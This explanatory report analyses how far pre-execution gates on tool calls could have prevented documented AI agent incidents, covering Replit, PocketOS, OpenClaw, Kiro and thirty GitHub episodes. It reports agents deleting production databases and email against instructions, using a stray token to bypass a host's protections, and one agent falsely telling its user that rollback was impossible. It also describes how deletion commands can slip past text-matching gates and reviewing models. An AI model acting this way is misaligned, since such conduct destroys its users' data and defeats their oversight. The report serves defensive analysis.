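# What fraction of real AI agent incidents could pre-execution gates have prevented?

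## What a pre-execution gate is, and how to tell whether it would have helped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. A tool might be a command line, a database connection, an email account or a payment service, and a request to use one is a tool call. A mistaken tool call can delete a company's records or send a private file to a stranger. A pre-execution gate is a check, outside the agent's own reasoning, that receives a proposed action before it runs and can block it or hold it for approval. Estimating how much of the harm done by agents such gates could have prevented means judging what would have happened with a gate in place, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a gate, an incident and prevention.

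*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines incidents as events involving agent use that directly or indirectly cause harm. For counting, it works better to define an incident slightly more narrowly, as an event in which an agent's action or output harmed a real party. An action that could have caused harm, but was stopped or happened to cause none, is a near miss. Near misses and researchers' demonstrations belong in separate counts because they show what agents can do without showing what harm agents have caused.

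### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose a developer is short of disk space and asks a coding agent to remove old build files from a project stored at `/work/shop`. The project has a `build` folder, which a compiler can recreate in minutes, and an `uploads` folder, which holds the only copy of some customers' photographs. The agent measures both folders, finds that `uploads` is far larger, and decides to delete it.

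At this point the model has only produced text, and nothing on the disk has changed. The text names a tool, the command line, and an argument, `rm -rf /work/shop/uploads`, which is the Unix command for deleting a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The program that surrounds the model reads this request and passes the command to the operating system, which deletes the files. The program then returns the output to the model, which chooses its next action. A gate checks the command after the program reads the request but before it passes the command to the operating system, because a later check could only report the deletion.

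Commercial agents put several checks in that gap. Anthropic documents six steps, in a fixed order, for its coding agent, Claude Code. Hooks, which are small programs that the user supplies, run first and can deny the call. Deny rules come next, followed by ask rules, which refer the call to a person or to the developer's own approval code. Claude Code then applies the session's permission mode, then any allow rules, and passes any call still undecided to the approval code. A deny rule blocks a call even if a hook has approved it, and even in the mode that skips permission prompts. But the user can choose a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and that mode also approves `rm` inside the working directory, except on certain protected and critical paths. In that mode, with no hook, deny rule or ask rule in place, Claude Code would delete the photographs without a prompt.

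### Kinds of gate

The simplest gate is a deny rule, which blocks any call that matches a pattern. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that intercepts `rm -rf /tmp/build`. A short script searches the command for `rm -rf` and, if it finds it, returns a denial with a reason, and the agent carries on with something else. The same script would have saved `uploads`. It would also have blocked the deletion of `build`, which the developer wanted, and it would have missed `find /work/shop/uploads -delete`, which also deletes `uploads`. In its guide to permission rules, Anthropic warns that a rule on command text "isn't a security boundary around the program".

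An allowlist blocks every action except those somebody has listed. Broad entries make it weaker. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. With that entry, an agent can use a Python script to delete anything the user can delete.

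A more discriminating gate checks a call's arguments against declared limits. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) specifies such a gate, which denies a refund above a maximum amount or in an unsupported currency. (Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, sells such tools.) The gate doesn't use a language model to evaluate calls, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same decision. For the clean-up, a policy could permit deletion only under `/work/shop/build`.

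Some policies also need a record of earlier calls. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, which can redirect it from its user's task. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the result may be a harmful sequence of tool calls that are each ordinary on their own. An example policy in *Tether* (2026) forbids uploading any file that the agent copied from a particular server list and has not rewritten since. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing, the policy can track the file directly. If it has only a general command line, each event is a string of text, and the policy can enforce the rule only approximately.

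A human approver can use knowledge that no rule contains. The developer knows what is in `uploads`, and a prompt showing the full path gives her a fair chance to refuse. But people who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and Trębacz and colleagues add that some users approve commands they lack the expertise to understand.

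Both companies have responded by giving the decision to a second model. OpenAI uses a separate agent to grade each request that crosses a security boundary, based on the user's intent, the environment and the likely impact. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the reviewer should be separate because the main agent is trained to finish tasks, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, a classifier has replaced prompts by default on several of the company's plans. A reviewing model can detect that an agent asked to delete build files is about to delete photographs. But its decisions are less predictable than a rule's, and OpenAI's testers misled their reviewer into approving commands. A gate's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-block rate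 is the share of legitimate actions it stops. Both companies have published these rates for their reviewers.

### Standing limits and instructions

A standing limit, such as narrow credentials or a machine with no internet access, makes an action impossible in advance, without judging each call. According to OpenAI's guide *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex has a sandbox that determines what it can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask. By default, the sandbox lets Codex write only in the current workspace and switches off the network. This would have protected the developer's other projects from the clean-up, but not `uploads`, which lies inside the workspace.

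Products do not always label standing limits and gates separately. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names the whole command-line tool removes the tool from the model's view, which is a standing limit. A deny rule for `rm` is a gate, because it leaves the tool available and checks each call. The difference affects the count, since an incident that only a standing limit such as a narrower credential could have stopped is not evidence for gates.

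Instructions in a prompt belong in neither group. The developer could have written "never touch uploads" at the top of her request, and the model would probably have complied, but no other component would have enforced the instruction. Anthropic says in its guide that such instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database despite written instructions to change nothing.

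### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security researchers studied what such checks can achieve long before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by users with different security clearances. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. A Honeywell system of the time failed the second requirement because it suspended its memory checks whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor failed the third, because nobody could verify its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions.

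Anderson's requirements are still useful for comparing gates. A ten-line hook is easy to analyse, but it fails the second requirement if the agent can delete files by a route that never triggers it. A reviewing model may be much harder to evade by changing the wording, but no one can test it completely.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. Write P(σ) for "the sequence of steps σ is acceptable". A monitor has to judge each run of the program by itself, so the rule must have the form of a test P on single runs. The monitor also cannot use knowledge of future steps. Two conditions follow:

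- If ¬P(τ) for some finite beginning τ, then ¬P(τσ) for every continuation σ. A run that has already gone wrong cannot become acceptable later.
- If ¬P(σ), then ¬P(σ[..i]) for some finite i, where σ[..i] stands for the first i steps. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some identifiable bad thing never happens. Schneider's example forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks the program from sending in the second.

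In the clean-up, a monitor can enforce "delete nothing under `uploads`" because the violation is visible in the call. It can also enforce "delete nothing until a backup has finished" if it remembers earlier steps. It can't enforce "follow every deletion with a backup eventually", because the agent could always still make the backup later. A rule against deleting files that somebody will need next month is unenforceable in practice, because the violation only appears when that person looks for the file, which is too late for halting the agent to help.

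Schneider's condition is necessary but not sufficient for a gate to work. The analysis assumes that the monitor can tell whether a step breaks the rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which extends the theory to tool-using agents, lists this among four assumptions that are harder to meet with such agents. For example, a rule about messages containing personal information is only as reliable as the judge that decides what counts as personal. The other difficulties come from irreversible external effects, actions that carry unlimited data, and untrusted content that influences what the agent proposes.

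### Three tests for a documented case

The theory suggests three questions to ask about any incident. Did the harmful step pass a point where something could intercept it? Was the information available at that point enough to distinguish the step from permitted work? Was the gate in force, and did it block the step?

A direct `rm` command passes the interception test. If the agent instead runs `python clean.py`, the gate receives only the command that launches the script, so it can detect that photographs will be deleted only if it has also inspected the script. Some gates do not receive every call. OpenAI's reviewer evaluates only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, so a deletion inside the workspace never reaches it. If the agent only advises the developer to delete `uploads` and she does it herself, there is no harmful tool call to stop.

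Whether a gate could have distinguished a harmful call from a wanted one depends on what it could read or look up at that moment. The commands for deleting `build` and `uploads` differ by one word, which is enough if a policy names the permitted folder or a reviewing model can see the developer's request. If a colleague had saved the photographs inside `build`, the harmful call would have been identical to the one the developer wanted, and only a gate that inspected the folder's contents could have told the two apart. Uchibeke concedes a similar limit, that the specification does not defend against actions within an agent's authorised scope that have unintended side effects.

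Applying this test requires records that outsiders often lack. Ezell and colleagues say that establishing causes requires activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and that public incident databases usually omit sensitive material such as the model's reasoning. If the record does not contain the call or its context, the answer should be "unknown" rather than "no", which widens the range of the estimate.

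The third question is whether a gate was missing or failed. The developer may have chosen a mode that skips prompts, or clicked "yes" without reading. The gate itself may also have broken down. In Claude Code, if a hook relies on an external tool server that is not connected, the hook produces an error and the call goes ahead, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's reviewer instead blocks the action when a review fails. If a gate received the harmful call and let it through, the incident counts against that gate. Gates can still be credited with the case only if a different gate would have had a good reason to block the same call.

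### Outcomes

An incident counts as "prevented by a gate" if a gate could have intercepted the harmful step and would have had enough information to distinguish it from permitted work. If the gate holds calls for a person's approval, there must also be reason to think the reviewer would have refused.

An incident counts as "limited by detection in time" if somebody could have noticed the harmful step after it ran, while the damage could still be contained. If the developer had kept hourly snapshots and been alerted to the mass deletion, she would have lost at most an hour's photographs. OpenAI advises Codex users to commit their work often so that they can roll back in small increments, though Codex doesn't export activity logs by default. Detection helps much less with disclosure, because a file that a stranger has already read can't be made private again.

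For some incidents, a gate could have prevented the harm and detection could also have helped. These count as "prevented by a gate" because the gate acts earlier, and a successful block leaves nothing to detect. Counting each incident only once keeps the shares from adding up to more than 100%. It also understates the value of detection, so each of these cases must keep a note that detection would have helped.

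All other incidents are classified as "neither", including those that only a standing limit would have stopped. For those, the entry should name the limit so that readers don't take "neither" to mean that nothing could have been done.

### Gates known beforehand and gates written afterwards

A gate counts as known beforehand if ordinary good practice recommended it before the incident. Confirmation before a recursive deletion is a plausible example. A gate written afterwards would have blocked the action, but someone would think of it only after reading the incident report. An example is "refuse to delete any folder called `uploads` that contains more than a thousand images and has no backup". If a vendor added a safeguard in response to an incident, it counts as known beforehand only for later incidents.

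Hindsight makes incidents look more preventable than they were, because the person writing the rule already knows which call did the damage and can easily find a pattern that matches it. The people who configured the agent had to choose rules for thousands of possible commands. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing gate policies, states that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. Even the right requirement may be incomplete. Schneider observed that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including those deep in the system.

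Rules written after an incident also avoid the consequences of blocking harmless calls. In Schneider's framework, enforcing a stricter policy always enforces any weaker policy it implies, and the strictest policy permits no runs at all. That policy would have prevented every agent incident on record, but also all the agents' useful work. A less extreme rule has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls in a year, of which 200 are recursive deletions and one of those destroys the photographs. Holding every recursive deletion for approval would catch the harmful call but also delay 199 harmless ones, about 2% of all legitimate calls. If the harmful call comes after 150 routine approvals, the developer may well approve it too.

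Each incident coded as "prevented by a gate" therefore needs a second label that records whether the gate was known before the incident or written after it. The more defensible figure counts only incidents whose gate was known beforehand. Including the rest gives a higher figure, which describes what gates could have done for people who already knew what would go wrong.

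## Deleted databases and a deleted inbox: Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw

Pre-execution gates have their best chance of preventing harm with deletions, because a single identifiable call usually does the damage, most tasks never need that call, and the data's owner would normally refuse it if asked. Four well-documented deletions from 2025 and 2026 fit this description to different degrees. In three of them, the agent acted against written instructions to ask first or to avoid destructive actions.

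### Replit and SaaStr's database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, began building an app on Replit on July 10, 2025. He isn't a programmer, and he worked by describing to Replit's agent what he wanted. Three days later the agent overwrote the app's database without asking, according to the timeline in Rebholz's *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (2025).

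Lemkin later declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's instruction file prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. Lemkin also gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr.

During the freeze, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, which runs the project's script named `db:push`. A script with that name conventionally changes a database's structure to match the current code, which can delete tables and their data. The agent needed no special credentials, because Replit then used one database for both development and the live app. SaaStr lost records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

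The exact command is known only from the agent's own messages after the event. These are weak evidence, because the agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back. The deletion is better established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it publicly. Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes.

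It is unclear how long the loss went unnoticed. Lemkin seems to have discovered it when he returned to work, since Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes a post wondering whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". The extent of the harm is also unclear. heise online reports that he lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr describes more than 100 hours of building before the deletion, so the figure may be the total time spent on the project rather than the amount of work lost. The app was a demo, though it held real data.

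### PocketOS and the Railway volume

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

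The agent ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for a token, a secret string that authenticates requests, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used the command-line program `curl` to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. Railway's system deleted the production volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

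The agent used a token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, which made each one "effectively root", or all-powerful. Railway's write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that this token covered the whole account but lists narrower ones that cover a single workspace, project or environment. Crane was wrong that no narrower kind existed, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface didn't make the right choice obvious.

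A narrower token might not have saved the volume. Live web domains presumably belong to the production environment, and none of the token types Abdelwahab describes allows domain changes while blocking deletions. He mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps that a user logs in to.

Their accounts of the loss also differ, mostly because they wrote at different times. On Saturday, Crane believed that the volume's backups had been deleted with it, and he restored a three-month-old copy. Drivers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer got all its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib,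 2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on Sunday. The lasting loss was therefore a weekend of disruption rather than three months of reservations.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Restoring the data took about 30 minutes once they were in direct contact, so most of the outage was spent waiting for someone who could find and restore the backup.

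### OpenClaw and Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. It had handled a test inbox well for weeks (Goldman 2026, Fortune), so she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software replaces a long conversation with a summary to stay within the model's limit on text. Yue said the summary left out her instruction (quoted in Willison 2026).

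Her screenshots show the agent running shell commands against her email account. One command includes a comment describing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that is not on a keep list. Another comment is an instruction for the agent to keep looping until it has cleared everything old. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and was still ordering it to stop at 6:03. Her messages from the phone had no effect, so she ran to the computer and stopped the agent there.

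Reports of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened. In The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent admits to trashing and archiving hundreds of messages, which fits the commands in the screenshots better than the other two accounts do. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored them, but she has apparently not published how many she recovered.

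The cause is not fully settled either. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in OpenClaw's files, but said she might have missed one.

### A deletion that the owner watched

Three days after Yue's post, Alexey Grigorev lost the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. According to his account, alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he knew what command the agent was about to run and let it proceed.

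Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records what it manages in a state file, which he had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform started to create everything again. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file, which listed the course platform's live systems. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner and simpler than deleting the duplicates individually.

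That seemed logical to Grigorev. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic snapshots and the surrounding network and servers. Grigorev had put the new site in the same setup as the course platform, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. This gave the agent credentials for all of it. He noticed when the platform went down. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

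### Would a gate have stopped them?

A gate could have intercepted each harmful call. The cases differ more in the information the gate would have had and in what the owner would have decided.

| Incident | Could a gate distinguish the call from permitted work? | Would the owner have refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes during the freeze, when Lemkin permitted no changes; less easily at other times | Almost certainly |
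| PocketOS | Cursor could see that the call deleted a volume; Railway could also see which environment the volume belonged to | Very likely, if the prompt said "production" |
| OpenClaw | Yes, since Yue had authorised no deletions | Yes; she objected within a minute |
| DataTalks.Club | Only from the list of resources, because the command alone looked appropriate | No when he saw the command; probably yes if he had seen the list |

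No gate appears to have been in force in the Replit and OpenClaw cases. SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a true code freeze. In principle, a gate could do so by blocking every change until the user lifts the freeze. It would only need to store whether a freeze is on, which takes two states, as in Schneider's example. It would block no legitimate work, because nobody should be making changes during a freeze.

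PocketOS is harder to judge because Crane's post doesn't establish whether Cursor's guardrails were switched on or received the `curl` command. He quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising that they can stop calls that would destroy production environments. If a guardrail received the command and let it through, the case counts against that gate. A gate at Railway could still have stopped the command, because Railway's system had more information about the volume.

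In the DataTalks.Club incident, a gate existed but the command skipped it. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for someone to type "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, which removes that wait. He might have typed "yes" anyway, because he found the agent's reasoning sound. But about an hour earlier, he had stopped the agent after seeing a list of unexpected resources, so a list naming the course database would probably have made him stop it again.

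All four cases can count as "prevented by a gate", and the gate was known before each incident. Lemkin and Yue had asked for approval first, Railway's dashboard already required confirmation before deleting a project, and Terraform had its own prompt. DataTalks.Club is the weakest example of the four, and a cautious count would leave it out. The count should also note that detection helped in the three database cases, because the owners recovered their data.

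### Where a confirmation step weakens

A confirmation step suits these calls because permanent deletions of live data are rare. Holding one for a few minutes causes little disruption, and the person who receives the prompt hasn't just clicked through 150 others. Some experimental evidence also supports confirmation. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents and found that user confirmation prevented the harm, while checks that match the text of an action did less well.

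A script can hide the deletion from a gate that checks only the command, as `python clean.py` could in the clean-up example. `npm run db:push` contains no word such as "delete" or "drop" for a text rule to match. The OpenClaw agent put its deletions in a loop, so a single approval could have authorised the removal of hundreds of messages. A gate at the database or mail service avoids both problems because it receives the actual deletions, whatever command produced them.

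However, a service that requires confirmation would stall automated deployment scripts, which have no person present to confirm. Such scripts also call Railway's interface, and Abdelwahab explains that they rely on it to carry out authenticated requests at once. Railway chose to delay deletions instead. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, and after the incident the company extended this to the older interface that the agent had called. Scripts still work, and a deletion is no longer permanent as soon as the call runs.

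A credential found by chance creates a different problem because it can let the agent bypass the gate. Railway had put most of its protections in the dashboard and its newer tools, and the PocketOS agent avoided them by sending a request directly to the older interface. This violated Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor run on every access. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that no agent can complete. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, would not meet that standard because an agent with a command line can look up and type the name. Approval by email, which he also suggests, would fail with an agent like Yue's that controls the inbox. A prompt on a separate device that the agent can't reach would be safer.

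Yue's case also involved an instruction that disappeared. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a test modelled on it. They gave tools for listing, reading and deleting email to an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. After about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), software compacted the conversation. A scripted message then prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

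In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email afterwards in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction survived. When the researchers had the user repeat the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. The experiment tested one model in a scripted inbox, so the percentages don't apply to Yue's agent, but the results show that her explanation is plausible. They also show that keeping the instruction in context reduces deletions but doesn't eliminate them.

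Summaries seem especially likely to lose this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped rules about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. An agent can reread project files, but many of the user's rules exist only in the conversation.

Compaction doesn't affect a gate that holds every deletion for approval, because the gate's rule sits outside the conversation. It could affect a reviewing model that infers the user's wishes from the same summary as the agent. *Governance Decay* (2026) argues that existing safeguards assume the constraint is still present when the agent decides, and it describes an attack that makes the summary more likely to omit a constraint. It proposes pinning constraints so that they survive compaction.

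### Separate credentials and backups

Separate databases were a simpler remedy for the Replit incident than a gate. Replit began separating development from production within days, and its agent can no longer modify the production database. This limit always applies and doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt. But developers still sometimes need to change the production database. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, including any removal of tables or columns. Its documentation describes a gate at this step, which flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

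The same approach would have helped in the other cases to varying degrees. Yue's agent could have made suggestions with read-only access to her email, which would have prevented it from deleting anything. Once she accepted some of the suggestions, though, it would have needed permission to delete, and a gate would have had to check that it removed only those messages. Grigorev's agent needed permission to delete duplicates from the start, but a separate cloud account for the new website would have kept the course platform out of its reach. He is now considering one. At PocketOS, nobody had deliberately given the agent access to production. Separate credentials would have helped only if PocketOS had also kept every other usable token out of the files the agent could read.

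Backups eventually restored all three databases, but each owner at first had reason to think his data was lost. Lemkin's agent told him so, Crane's most recent visible copy was three months old, and Grigorev's snapshots had vanished from his console. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered using copies that their hosting companies held and neither founder had known about. A backup offers little protection against an agent whose credentials can delete it. Grigorev has since added copies that Terraform does not manage and a nightly job that restores the latest backup and runs a query on it. He has also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, because the course platform would still be offline during a restoration, even from a tested backup.

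## Gates that existed and did not hold: Amazon Kiro and thirty coding-agent episodes

No gate appears to have been in force when Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's records or when OpenClaw cleared Summer Yue's inbox. According to press reports, Amazon did normally require a second person to approve changes to live systems, but one of its agents deleted part of a live system anyway. Anyone counting preventable incidents has to decide whether such a case is evidence for gates or against them.

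### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, went down in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption that began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

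The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* attributes this to the engineer's unusually broad permissions, which Kiro inherited, so the two-person approval requirement never applied. Adversa AI sells a control layer for agents, so it has an interest in this reading. It also says that an engineer who was watching understood too late what was about to happen, which The Decoder's account does not mention.

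In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on) could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It described the incident as a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions, with no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

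The two explanations are compatible. Kiro's decision would explain why anything tried to delete the environment, and the engineer's role would explain why nothing stopped it. But several facts remain in dispute:

- **The deletion.** Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.
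- **A second outage.** Amazon employees told the Financial Times about another incident, involving the company's Q Developer tool. Amazon first said that it had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".
- **The approval rule.** A second person's approval was reportedly normal before the outage, yet Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. A customary approval that no software enforced would fit both statements.

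Later retellings changed the facts that matter most for judging a gate. Gizmodo describes the two-person approval as something Kiro itself normally requires, so someone classifying the incident from that account would record a failed gate in the product. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated summary, calls the changes "unauthorized", although the engineers had reportedly allowed them. Anyone relying on it would record an agent that exceeded its authority. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting both the allegation and Amazon's denial.

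Company records can change too. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents for a later meeting about outages originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI disappeared before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

Amazon also said in its defence that Kiro, by default, asks for authorization before taking any action. Kiro's public documentation is less clear. *Privacy and security* says that shell commands need the user's approval unless the user has listed them as trusted, but that the default mode applies most file changes immediately. *Autopilot* describes the same default mode as running commands "without asking for approval at each step". Both pages date from 2026, so they don't establish how Amazon's engineers had set up the agent in December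 2025. If the engineer approved the deletion, or had trusted the command in advance, then a one-person gate existed and did not stop the deletion.

### How to count it

The deletion probably passes the interception test, since AWS's own systems would have had to carry it out. It is less clear whether a reviewer would have refused it. Adversa AI notes that human engineers regularly repair a broken system by deleting and recreating it, so a colleague might have agreed with Kiro. The public record contains neither the request nor the information a reviewer would have had. A cautious analyst should therefore code the case as "unknown". A more generous one can code it as "prevented by a gate" and label the gate as known beforehand, because two-person approval was reportedly already normal.

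A narrower role would also have prevented the deletion, but that is a standing limit, so it doesn't count as prevention by a gate. AWS has since made such limits easier to set. In December 2026 it previewed separate identities for agents and other programs, so they no longer need to share one access role (林, 2026, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*). An agent with its own identity doesn't have to inherit an engineer's excess permissions, though someone still has to choose the right permissions for it.

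Peer review of production changes might not slow agents much. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's Kiro team. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls, so a gate would need to check about 3% of them. That share would be higher for work like Kiro's in December, because an agent that repairs systems would make more changes than one that diagnoses them. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer", or whether the new review covers an agent's access.

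### Yan's thirty episodes

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) looked for cases in which a coding agent crossed a boundary that its user had relied on. The cases came from GitHub, where developers report faults as "issues". A script ranked 1,161 public issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, giving higher scores to those that mentioned a consequential action, an expectation of control, and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan screened 106 issues and reconstructed 30 episodes from those that qualified.

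For each episode, Yan compared the boundary the person relied on with what the software enforced, and sorted the mismatches into four kinds of gap.

| Kind of gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or which component enforced it | 17 | Claude Code did not load a folder's safety rules for some edits, and a corrupted file reached the backups |
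| Soft instruction treated as hard: the person relied on a written request as if software enforced it | 5 | A user asked Gemini CLI to show a list before deleting old notes, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
| Unseen capability: the person did not know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in ten saved code changes |
| Broken hard control: the person correctly understood an enforced control, and it failed | 3 | Codex gave its command line settings that the user had told it to withhold |

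Only some of the 17 episodes of unclear enforcement involve a failed gate. In one, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off the user's hooks and project permissions for three days, while the product's diagnostic reported no problem. Five of the 17 involve recovery features, such as one in which a resumed session displayed old work as current. In another, Codex blocked deletions that the user had authorised, because a hidden policy overrode the visible setting. That was one of three episodes in which software blocked wanted actions and left no way forward.

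The episodes involving soft instructions resemble Yue's case, and a gate might well have helped in them. In one, Claude Code failed to move some folders and deleted the originals, destroying five project directories that had no backup. Requiring confirmation before a recursive deletion would have given the user a chance to refuse. The case of the notes is less clear-cut, because a commenter pointed out that the user's unpunctuated instruction could be misread.

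None of these counts is a rate. Yan deliberately chose well-documented cases, and an issue qualified only if it described an expected control and an apparent failure of a boundary or recovery feature. A gate that blocked a bad command would probably not lead to such an issue. The 3 broken controls in 30 episodes therefore don't mean that hard controls fail 10% of the time. Calculating a miss rate would require the number of harmful actions the controls blocked, which Yan's sample doesn't include.

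The selection and coding have other weaknesses. Yan picked the first 16 issues without recording why, then read script-generated extracts of the 90 highest-ranked remaining issues. Of those extracts, 56 left out some of the text. Yan left another 510 promising issues unread, although each batch was still revealing new kinds of fault. The 30 episodes come from 24 technical problems, so some episodes describe the same fault. Yan did all the coding alone and skipped a planned check for consistency. In 12 episodes, the only evidence of what went wrong is the reporter's account.

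### When people noticed

No report described anyone noticing a problem before the agent's action began. People noticed during the action in 9 episodes, afterwards but before further effects in 5, and only after damage had occurred in 16. Yan included only episodes with real consequences, so cases where a person read a prompt and refused a dangerous command would rarely appear. Their absence therefore doesn't show that approval prompts never work.

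The outcomes of later intervention are better evidence about detection. In the 22 episodes where people tried to contain the problem and the outcome is known, they succeeded fully in 6, partly in 8 and not at all in 8. Stopping an agent sometimes caused new trouble. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" during unwanted edits, and the agent stopped editing but then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether that would erase unsaved work. Relying on detection therefore requires both someone who notices the problem in time and a way to restore the earlier state.

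### Fourteen deny rules and a deleted branch

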